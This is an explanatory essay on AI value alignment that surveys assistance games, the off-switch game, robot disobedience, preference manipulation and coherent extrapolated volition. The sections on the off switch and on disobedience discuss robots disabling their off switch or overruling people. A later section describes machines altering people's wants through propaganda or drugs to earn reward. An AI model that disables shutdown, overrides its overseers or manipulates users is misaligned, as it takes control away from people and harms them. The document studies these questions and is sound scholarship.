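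Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which a teaching human can reveal the goal with a single action. Two actions may work equally well, but the human can use the choice between them as a signal. Standard inference from behaviour misses this signal, which limits how much it can learn. The players need some shared understanding of what the signals mean, but *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for developing one over repeated games.

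### The off switch

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal if someone switches it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal would remove that reason. The robot in the game can act at once, bypassing the human; tell her its plan and let her decide whether to switch it off; or switch itself off.

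Suppose the action is worth either +4 or −6 to her, with equal probability, and only she can tell which.

| Robot's choice | If the action is worth +4 | If it is worth −6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | 4 | −6 | −1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to someone who always judges correctly | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Defer to someone who errs 40% of the time | 2.4 | −2.4 | 0 |

If a person judges perfectly whether an action is good for her, the robot can learn this from her decision to allow or stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. The proof holds however odd her ends are, because she will allow exactly those actions that serve them.

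If she errs with probability $e$, deferring is worth $2 - 5e$. This is negative once $e$ passes 0.4, so the robot should then switch itself off without asking. If the two values were +6 and −4 instead, acting would be worth 1 and deferring $3 - 5e$, so above the same error rate the robot should act without asking. Ignoring a person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the child switch it off.

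But the robot can't learn the value of $e$ from behaviour alone. Suppose a woman stops her robot whenever it starts to vacuum before breakfast. She may hate the noise and judge correctly every time, or she may want a clean floor and press the button by mistake every time. The robot should stop in the first case and carry on in the second. Her behaviour is the same in both, so the value of asking her depends on a model of her rationality that the robot must get from another source.

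Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also work out how much a robot gains by deferring if its belief about the action's value $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that she allows an action worth $U$, and let $C$ be the event that she overrules what the robot would otherwise have done. Compared with the robot's best alternative, deferring gains

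$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, \Pr(C)$$

The slope $\pi'(U)$ measures how much more willing she is to allow an action as it gets better. The slope is zero if her decisions don't depend on the action's value. The formula also shows that a robot is more willing to defer when it is more uncertain. But a designer can't simply make it as uncertain as possible, because it would then be bad at choosing what to propose.

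The result also depends on her decision being the robot's only source of information. If the robot could find out what she wants another way, it might do better to disable the switch, find out, and decide for itself.

### When to disobey

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders and uses them to estimate what the person wants. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. The more mistakes she makes, the more she eventually gains from the robot's occasional disobedience. These results assume that the robot has the right model of her.

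A robot can fail badly if it considers too narrow a range of things people might want. Suppose it describes drinks only by how much coffee and milk they contain, and scores each drink by a weighted sum of the two. A medium drink has more of both than a small one and less of both than a large one. No choice of weights ranks the medium drink strictly first, so the robot will always treat an order from a customer who prefers medium drinks as a mistake, and she will never get one.

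In simulations, robots that lacked some of the features people cared about obeyed too little, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that it is much safer to include too many features than too few. This is a good practical argument for allowing odd ends. In the extreme case, however, every drink on every day would have its own feature, and the robot would never correct a person's slip.

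They also suggest a way for a robot to detect that it is missing features. It obeys the first ten orders regardless and checks whether it could have explained each one taken alone. If it often couldn't, it keeps obeying. In the simulations, this helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others. The robot would keep obeying a customer with unusual tastes, but also one who was making a mistake it couldn't explain.

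### Changing the person instead of serving her

Armstrong and Mindermann point out a "darker side" to the argument for disobedience. If a robot can serve an error-prone person better by overruling her, it may be able to serve her better still by taking control of her behaviour. A mild version of this already happens when a program shows people manipulative adverts, sees them buy the product, and concludes that they really like it.

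Even someone who makes no mistakes isn't safe. Suppose a woman wants to write a good novel. She can get at most 1 unit of reward a day, and because writing is hard she will get only 10 in the next 100 days. A machine could alter her, by propaganda, drugs or brain surgery, so that she looks at a flashing light once a day and otherwise carries on almost as before. If the light is now what she wants, she gets the full 100. If she still really wants to write, and the machine has merely forced her to behave differently, she gets 9.5. The machine gives the first interpretation a probability of only 1 per cent, but the expected value of altering her is

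$$0.01 \times 100 + 0.99 \times 9.5 \approx 10.4$$

which is more than the 10 she would get if left alone. The machine can choose which end to give her, so it will look for one that is very easy to satisfy and barely interferes with the old one. If she plans badly, it doesn't even need a new end, because it can gain by turning her into a perfect pursuer of the old one. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their mathematics doesn't capture mental integrity or self-determination.

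An assistance game doesn't fully prevent this. Because $\theta$ is fixed at the start, the machine normally gets no credit for satisfying wants that it creates later, but it can get credit if the fixed end includes a condition, such as "a novel, unless something makes me want the light, and then the light". That end is gerrymandered, but a machine that admits arbitrary ends can't give it a probability of zero. There are also good reasons not to rule out conditional ends, since a man who likes rock may well want his radio to play jazz if he ever comes to prefer it.

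The problem is worse for ends that have no justification. If the woman watched the light only because she thought it improved her prose, learning that it didn't could make her stop, but no fact will correct a new terminal preference. She can't say why she wants to look at the light, but if writing was a terminal preference, she couldn't say why she wanted to write either, so anyone who rejects the new end as groundless has to reject the old one too.

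A critic of the machine can still object to how she got the new end, or point out that she never agreed to the change. These seem to be the right objections, but a robot would need further normative assumptions to act on them. It couldn't just discount every end with an accidental cause, because those ends include the football supporter's loyalty to the local club and much else that people care about.

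A machine can also change people without aiming to. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses the term "performative target shift" for the way an AI system's actions can alter the values by which people later judge it. For example, people who often deal with AI systems may gradually become more willing to let them act on their own.

### Whose preferences count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask what a machine should maximise when a person's preferences can change. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so the first one gives him a reward of −100, but it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one gives him +100. The total is positive from the third theory onwards, so a system that maximises the sum of his reactions as they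 occur will convert him.

They compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count, and find a serious drawback in each.

| What the machine maximises | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Each moment's reward, by the person's preferences at that moment | Often rewards changing people so that they are easier to please |
| Total reward, by their final preferences | Ignores any earlier objection to being changed |
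| Total reward, by their initial preferences | Can stop people from changing their minds |
| Total reward, by the preferences they would have had without the machine | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still influence them badly |
| Each moment's reward, but without altering how their preferences would have developed | May prevent the machine from doing much at all |
| Only the next moment's reward | Makes the machine less capable, and can still favour clickbait |
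| Total reward, by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
| An outcome that no set of preferences they could come to have rates below inaction | May leave inaction as the only option |

Whether a machine should follow a person's preferences at one time or at each moment matters for Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. If it follows his Monday preferences, it should book the agonising operation for Tuesday, but if it follows his preferences at each moment, it should book the milder one for Wednesday.

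The last rule in the table can rule out nearly everything, like the worst-case planning that keeps a robot away from lava, even though it looks the most respectful. It already forbids the system from showing Bob anything, since his original self would object. The more ends a person could come to have, the more likely it is that one of their possible selves would object to any given action.

Carroll and colleagues also note that the right rule may depend on facts outside the mathematical model. Suppose we keep Bob's numbers but replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons, which he hates at first and then comes to love. Many people would then want the system to go ahead. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a general theory of whose preferences count.

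### Minecraft houses and omelettes

For years, researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, because planning under uncertainty about someone's ends takes an enormous amount of computation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced that computation by an exponential factor and dropped the requirement that the human be rational. Even so, later games typically had fewer than 20 possible goals.

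In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) solved an assistance game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. Their assistant helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. A neural network predicts what the house will look like and what the player will do next, and the assistant uses these predictions to choose its actions. With a simulated player, it built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the player's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for a human expert. The assistant also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

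To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a model of how people play. Models that chose nearly the best actions for their reward predicted real players badly, finishing about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes while real people finished 25 per cent. Training with a model that combined planning with imitation of real players produced better assistants. The researchers had recorded five people building houses from plans they had been given, so they knew what each person was trying to build and could relate those goals to behaviour, which they couldn't have done from behaviour alone.

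The goals were also far from arbitrary, because the researchers drew them from a collection of houses, while nearly all of the $10^{400}$ possible arrangements are random jumbles of blocks. A player who wanted a particular jumble for its own sake would get very little help, because the assistant could not infer from the blocks already in place where the next one belonged.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework to assistants based on language models. Its program asks a question only if the estimated benefit of the answer outweighs the burden on the user. In one test, the program did kitchen tasks, such as making an omelette, for simulated users with unstated preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. It satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of these preferences, compared with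 44 per cent for a model trained to ask good questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions.

Those results relied on giving the program examples of other users' preferences. Without the examples, it satisfied about 50 per cent. The examples helped even with users unlike any in them, so part of the program's success came from information about what people tend to want, much as Lewis's interpreter relies on principles of humanity. Someone with unusual tastes would presumably benefit less. Language models simulated the users and supplied the program's predictions of how users would answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested the program with real people.

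*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) removes the need for designers to list every possible goal in advance. Its assistant describes goals in ordinary language and can add or drop them as a conversation goes on. It can therefore account for ends that no designer thought of, provided the user says something that hints at them.

An assistant may not need to know a person's ends. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) train a coding assistant to increase what its user can achieve and to leave important decisions to the user. In an 18-person study, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time, even though it made 38 per cent fewer suggestions. This approach suits people with arbitrary ends, because the assistant doesn't have to guess what they will do with their options. But some people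 want fewer options. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who asks her assistant to refuse any unhealthy food she requests in future. An assistant that aimed only to keep her options open would order the food anyway.

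## Coherent extrapolated volition: from what people want to what they value

The woman who asks her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food expects to want something she would rather not want. An assistant could infer both wants correctly and still not know which to act on. Some philosophers would say it should act on what she values, and some of them think her values are whatever she would still want after correcting her wants. If they are right, a machine might infer people's values by working out how such corrections would change their wants.

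### The unwilling addict

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described two drug addicts who have the same physical addiction and always give in to it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and tries everything he can to overcome it. He wants the drug, but he also wants to abstain, and he wants to act on the second desire. Frankfurt calls this last want a *second-order volition*, a want about which of one's desires should lead to action. The other addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may feel just as torn but doesn't care which desire he acts on.

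An observer who recorded only whether each man took the drug would have identical records and conclude that both men preferred taking the drug to abstaining. A fuller record might help, since the unwilling addict may throw away his supply or check into a clinic. But a wanton can also reason and plan, so he might do the same on a day when his desire to abstain happened to be stronger.

An observer also can't assume that second-order volitions are better founded than other wants. Frankfurt notes that a person may form them capriciously, with no basis at all. A customer could wish, for no reason, that she didn't like pistachio.

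Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asks why such a wish should have special authority. If a second-order volition is just another desire, it only adds to the conflict, and a person might not care which of his second-order desires won. Frankfurt answers that someone who commits himself decisively to a desire has settled the question at every higher level. Watson thinks this is arbitrary, because it amounts to refusing to ask the question again.

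### Wanting and valuing

Watson proposes that people have two sources of motivation, their desires and their judgements about what is worth doing. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child, and a squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. Neither sees any value in the act, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. This distinction differs from the one between "wanting" and liking in the brain, because people can enjoy things they don't value.

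Watson also compares two men who abstain from sex. One thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil, and sees nothing good in acting on them. The other has decided that a celibate life would be the most fulfilling, but regards the pleasure he gives up as a real loss. Their behaviour doesn't show which man thinks he is losing something.

According to Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that he would describe, when calm and not deceiving himself, as making up a good and defensible life. Watson admits that valuing is hard to distinguish from wanting by behaviour, since valuing something partly involves wanting it, and wanting it involves being disposed to try to get it. Behaviour still provides some evidence, because we would doubt that someone held a value if he never felt inclined to act on it, even in suitable circumstances. Asking him also helps, but the timing matters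 because a strong desire can temporarily change what he says is worthwhile.

Watson allows that people value some activities only because they have an appetite for them, and that they would feel a loss if tasteless capsules replaced their meals. A customer can therefore value eating what she likes, even though nothing justifies her liking pistachio and few people would mention it in an account of the good life.

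Values can be as hard to justify as desires. A man might calmly and sincerely say that the good life consists of counting blades of grass. Piper objects in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that Watson has only moved the regress from desires to values unless he can give reasons for holding such values.

### Valuing under ideal conditions

In *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), David Lewis proposed that something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, whether or not we value it now. He took valuing something to mean wanting to want it, and the ideal conditions to be imagining it as fully and vividly as possible. The unwilling addict may imagine the drug's effects perfectly, because he knows them well, and still not want to want them.

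The definition leaves open who "we" are. If all people would end up valuing the same things, those things are values for everyone, but if some would go on valuing different things however vividly they imagined them, a thing could be a value for one group and not for another. The definition also covers more than morality, since something like eating pistachio could meet it without being anyone's duty. Smith (1989), in the same symposium, offered a similar theory of what makes acts right, and pointed out that Lewis was analysing what it is for anything to be a value.

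### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) applied a similar idea to the question of what a superintelligent machine should do. In his example, Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he guesses wrongly and asks for box A. Anyone who knew this and handed him box A wouldn't be helping him. Yudkowsky says Fred's *decision* is to take box A, but his *volition* is for box B.

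Humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition* is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together, to the extent that their wants would then agree. Yudkowsky proposed that a machine work this out and act on it. He meant this as a starting point, because people under those conditions might want to replace the machine with something else.

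To find out what a person would want, the machine would model her mind and predict the effects of changing it, for example by adding knowledge, giving her a year to think, or letting her mature for fifty years. Yudkowsky describes the result as a question of simple fact. If the machine can predict what she would say after the changes, it doesn't have to divide her behaviour into a planner and a reward function, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule out the prediction. But somebody still has to make a normative assumption about which changes would correct her wants, for example that a year of thinking would do so but a year of propaganda wouldn't.

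### What the corrections remove

Knowing more removes wants that depend on false beliefs. If the woman who climbs the stairs to save time learned how fast the lift was, she would take it. Thinking faster improves people's choice of means. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thought, this person would still want the banana but would find a simpler way to get it, using three ropes and a teddy bear.

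People can lose an end by becoming more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, saying that Steve hurts people. The machine examines Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, but also that he believes hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified by his decision if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky would therefore exclude the killing from Fred's volition. The same reasoning would exclude the unwilling addict's craving.

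These corrections may leave a taste for pistachio unchanged, because a customer who likes it may have no false beliefs about it, no further purpose in eating it, and no wish to lose the taste. The same applies to the indifference of Parfit's man, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, provided he is content to be like that.

New information could still change a brute end without correcting anything. The customer might stop liking pistachio after watching a film about how a factory makes it, even if the film gave her no reason to dislike the flavour. A machine's prediction of this change wouldn't establish whether it was an improvement.

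Reflection might also give people new ends that seem arbitrary to them now. Yudkowsky imagines an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for no reason that we could understand. In his view, the machine shouldn't fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. It should need much stronger evidence to promote something than to prevent its loss. It should be especially reluctant to promote an end if the prediction is uncertain, if the person's wants contradict one another, or if she couldn't now understand why she would come to have that end.

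This is a sensible way to treat an end that nobody can explain, but it favours ends that are easy to explain. A present-day person who craves mud for its own sake couldn't explain the craving either, but he already has it, so the machine wouldn't need to extrapolate to find it.

### The order of reflection

Even a fully informed person might reach different ends by different routes. Suppose a man wishes he were both more loyal to his home town and more ambitious, and the two values start equally strong, at 5 each. Becoming more loyal would raise his loyalty to 7 and reduce his ambition to 3, and becoming more ambitious would do the reverse. At each step, the machine grants the wish for more of whichever value is stronger.

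The machine has to break the first tie somehow. If it strengthens loyalty first, loyalty becomes the stronger value, so the machine strengthens it again and the man stays at home. If it strengthens ambition first, he leaves. He would approve of either result once he had reached it, so asking him afterwards wouldn't show that the machine had chosen the wrong order.

A further problem is that the changes also affect the standard used to judge them. Yudkowsky points out that the machine can't begin by asking how a person would define wisdom if she were wiser, because it doesn't yet know what "wiser" means to her. It can instead start by asking how she would define wisdom if she knew more and thought faster, make her wiser by that definition, and then ask again. But a different starting definition could produce a different result.

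Yudkowsky accepts that there may be several stable end points, each best by its own standard, and would be content with any that gave people a good place to live. He would let the machine vary only how far it extrapolated and which of two orders it used, so that the designers couldn't search for a result they liked. If neither order produced agreement, the machine should stop, and one possible finding is that "Humanity doesn't want anything coherent".

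### Hopes and doubts about convergence

Many disagreements might disappear under reflection because they depend on different beliefs about the facts, poor reasoning, or impulses that people would rather not have. Yudkowsky also suggests that hatred cancels out, because groups that hate each other have conflicting wishes, while the wishes of people who care about everyone reinforce one another.

People can also agree on what to do without having the same ends. Someone who loves pistachio and someone who loves vanilla may both want a world in which people choose their own ice cream. Yudkowsky expected the machine to settle on a few background rules instead of arranging the details of people's lives, so most arbitrary tastes would not prevent agreement.

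When wants conflict, Yudkowsky would weigh them by strength, so a strong, settled wish of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60 per cent. For example, among 100 people, if each person in the larger group counted for 1 and each in the smaller group for 7, the totals would be 60 and 70. But this requires a scale for comparing the strength of different people's wants, and the choice of scale would affect the outcome.

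*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a forum post, gives a reason to doubt that people's wants would converge. It contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, could end up with every cell off. Their present wants are far apart, but their corrected wants might not be, since the hunter might find the puzzle fascinating if he had grown up with computers. That interest would come from a different upbringing, though, and it is not obvious why it should count as what he really wanted all along.

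Sharon Street's *ideally coherent eccentrics* raise a more fundamental doubt. They are imaginary people who know all the relevant facts and reason perfectly, but have very strange ends. One wants only to count blades of grass, and another, a version of Caligula, wants above all to make other people suffer. Street argues that they need not be making a mistake, because what a person has reason to do depends on the values he starts with. If that is right, information and consistency alone can't guarantee that everyone will converge on the same values.

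The eccentrics are hypothetical, so they don't show that real people would fail to agree. Yudkowsky hopes for agreement because humans share much of their psychology, not because he has a proof that any rational being would reach the same conclusions. He thinks it quite unlikely that there is a single moral theory for everyone to discover. How far people would converge therefore depends on human psychology, and nobody has yet been able to test this by experiment.

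People's extrapolated wishes could also converge on something bad. Yudkowsky imagines that only 20 per cent of people would turn out to care about fairness, and that the rest might vote to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them, which wouldn't harm the voters themselves. As a safeguard, he considers a "Last Judge" who could look at the predicted outcome and stop the machine, but not adjust it.

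### Choosing the corrections

The proposal still relies on normative assumptions about which changes improve a person. A religious teacher might think that people would see their real values if they prayed more, and a Stoic might think they would if they felt less. Yudkowsky's list is more neutral than either, because nearly everyone wants to avoid mistakes about which box holds the diamond, but its later items are less neutral. For example, whether growing up further together would correct a hermit's love of solitude or merely wear it down depends on what one thinks of solitude.

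Yudkowsky recognises that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. He tests his list by asking what advice he would give to terrorists designing a superintelligence who sincerely feared getting it wrong. He thinks each side would tell the other to include everyone and to look beyond its present convictions. This is a good argument for humility, but it works only on people who already suspect that their deepest convictions might be mistaken, so a coherent Caligula who wanted his cruelty to last would have no reason to follow the advice.

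*The Specification Trap* questions whether there is always a correct answer. It draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. If Berlin was right, thinking for longer wouldn't reveal how much of one is worth giving up for the other, and a machine that returned a single answer would have chosen the trade-off itself. The paper also warns that a fixed statement of values will go out of date as AI changes what words such as "consent" mean in practice. This warning applies less to Yudkowsky's machine, which can revise its own instructions.

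### Norms in place of preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences, corrected or not, are the wrong target. They criticise what they call the *preferentist* approach, the view that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, and that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of one person or the combined preferences of many.

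They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values. Knowing that someone prefers one film to another, a machine can predict little about which films she would like next unless it also knows whether she cares about the acting or the jokes. Utility theory doesn't help with the values themselves, because it specifies how an agent can pursue its ends consistently but not which ends are acceptable, and so doesn't rule out ends like Caligula's.

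Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that satisfying informed preferences would be better than satisfying actual ones. But some changes in values don't come from learning anything. A person may take up a new way of life, or adapt to oppression by wanting less, and their new preferences need not be better or worse informed than their old ones. They also think it far from clear how anyone could put coherent extrapolated volition into practice.

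One proposal is that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. The assistant should admit when it isn't sure what someone wants, avoid pretending to know the answer to a hard choice, leave people free to change their values, and refuse to harm others. Under this proposal, the people affected should negotiate these standards.

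This approach deals well with some odd ends. If a man reached for the salt to put in his coffee, a good assistant would tell him it wasn't sugar, then let him add it if he still wanted to. It wouldn't need to decide whether salty coffee was a sensible thing to want, but it would have to judge whether he had understood the warning. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that an assistant must learn each user's preferences, a task they treat as separate from learning how to help. Norms for assistants therefore reduce the damage from misreading someone's ends, but the assistant still has to infer them.

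Negotiation also brings back the problem of choosing corrections. Where people haven't reached an agreement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that those people would agree on if they negotiated. Somebody then has to decide how well informed the imaginary negotiators are and how much bargaining power each has.

### What researchers mean by values, and whose they count

For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. They chose the papers from those citing four influential works on training AI systems with human feedback. Since such training usually relies on people's comparisons, the sample may exaggerate how much the whole field depends on preferences. The finding is still striking because Smart and colleagues kept only papers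 in which values were a central concern. They added a question about whether each paper defined values after noticing how few did.

A better definition wouldn't settle whose values a system should serve. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) compares AI systems to agents who act for others, such as managers acting for shareholders. A system can go wrong because its objective is wrong, because people can't see what it is doing, or because it serves some people at the expense of others. Predictive policing can combine all three. A system trained on biased arrest records may mislead the police about where crime occurs, and the neighbourhoods it affects most have the least power to correct it.

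LaCroix concludes that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up for it, and that institutions must keep answering these questions as circumstances change. Yudkowsky's answer to "for whom" is everyone now alive, but this leaves hard cases such as infants. An infant's mind, extrapolated on its own, might never become anything like an adult's, and Yudkowsky would let the rest of humanity decide whether it should. A majority of extrapolated people could then determine what sort of person a child becomes, much as a majority of raters can determine which chatbot everybody gets.

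### The case for respecting odd wants

A preferentist can reply that people's wants deserve weight simply because they are theirs. Watson quotes the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry, who held that anything in which someone takes an interest thereby has value. On this view, the man's desire for mud is already some reason to let him have it. He doesn't have to show that mud is good, that he would still want it after fifty years of reflection, or that other people would approve.

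The economist John Harsanyi gave this idea a mathematical form. Suppose that every person and the machine satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, that all the people share the same beliefs, and that the machine prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. Harsanyi proved that the machine's utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs:

$$U(x) = \sum_{i} w_i\, U_i(x)$$

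Here $U_i$ is person $i$'s utility function and $w_i$ is its weight. Harsanyi also argued for equal weights, on the grounds that someone who didn't know which of these people he would be should treat each as equally likely. The formula doesn't depend on why people want things, so a craving for mud counts in the same way as a wish for health. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that real people don't always satisfy the axioms. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and security without political freedom may be unable to rank the two, and then no utility function describes her preferences exactly.

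That objection weakens the theorem more than the moral idea behind it. Role-based norms and extrapolated volitions both let other people's judgements override what a person says she wants, and someone with unusual ends has the most to fear from this. She will have few allies in a negotiation, and others will be quick to assume that she would change her mind if she thought harder. Yudkowsky takes this worry seriously, writing in *What I Think, If Not Why* that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and acted on his behalf. He thinks that in everyday life, if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter.

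Yudkowsky makes an exception for very powerful machines. If Fred told a genie to stop arguing and grant a wish that would kill him, he sees little moral difference between giving Fred that genie and shooting him. A preferentist could accept this exception, since Fred presumably wants to stay alive. The unwilling addict is a harder case, because both the craving and the wish to be free of it are his own. Giving weight to both doesn't settle which should prevail, and if the machine follows the stronger one, it will give him the drug.
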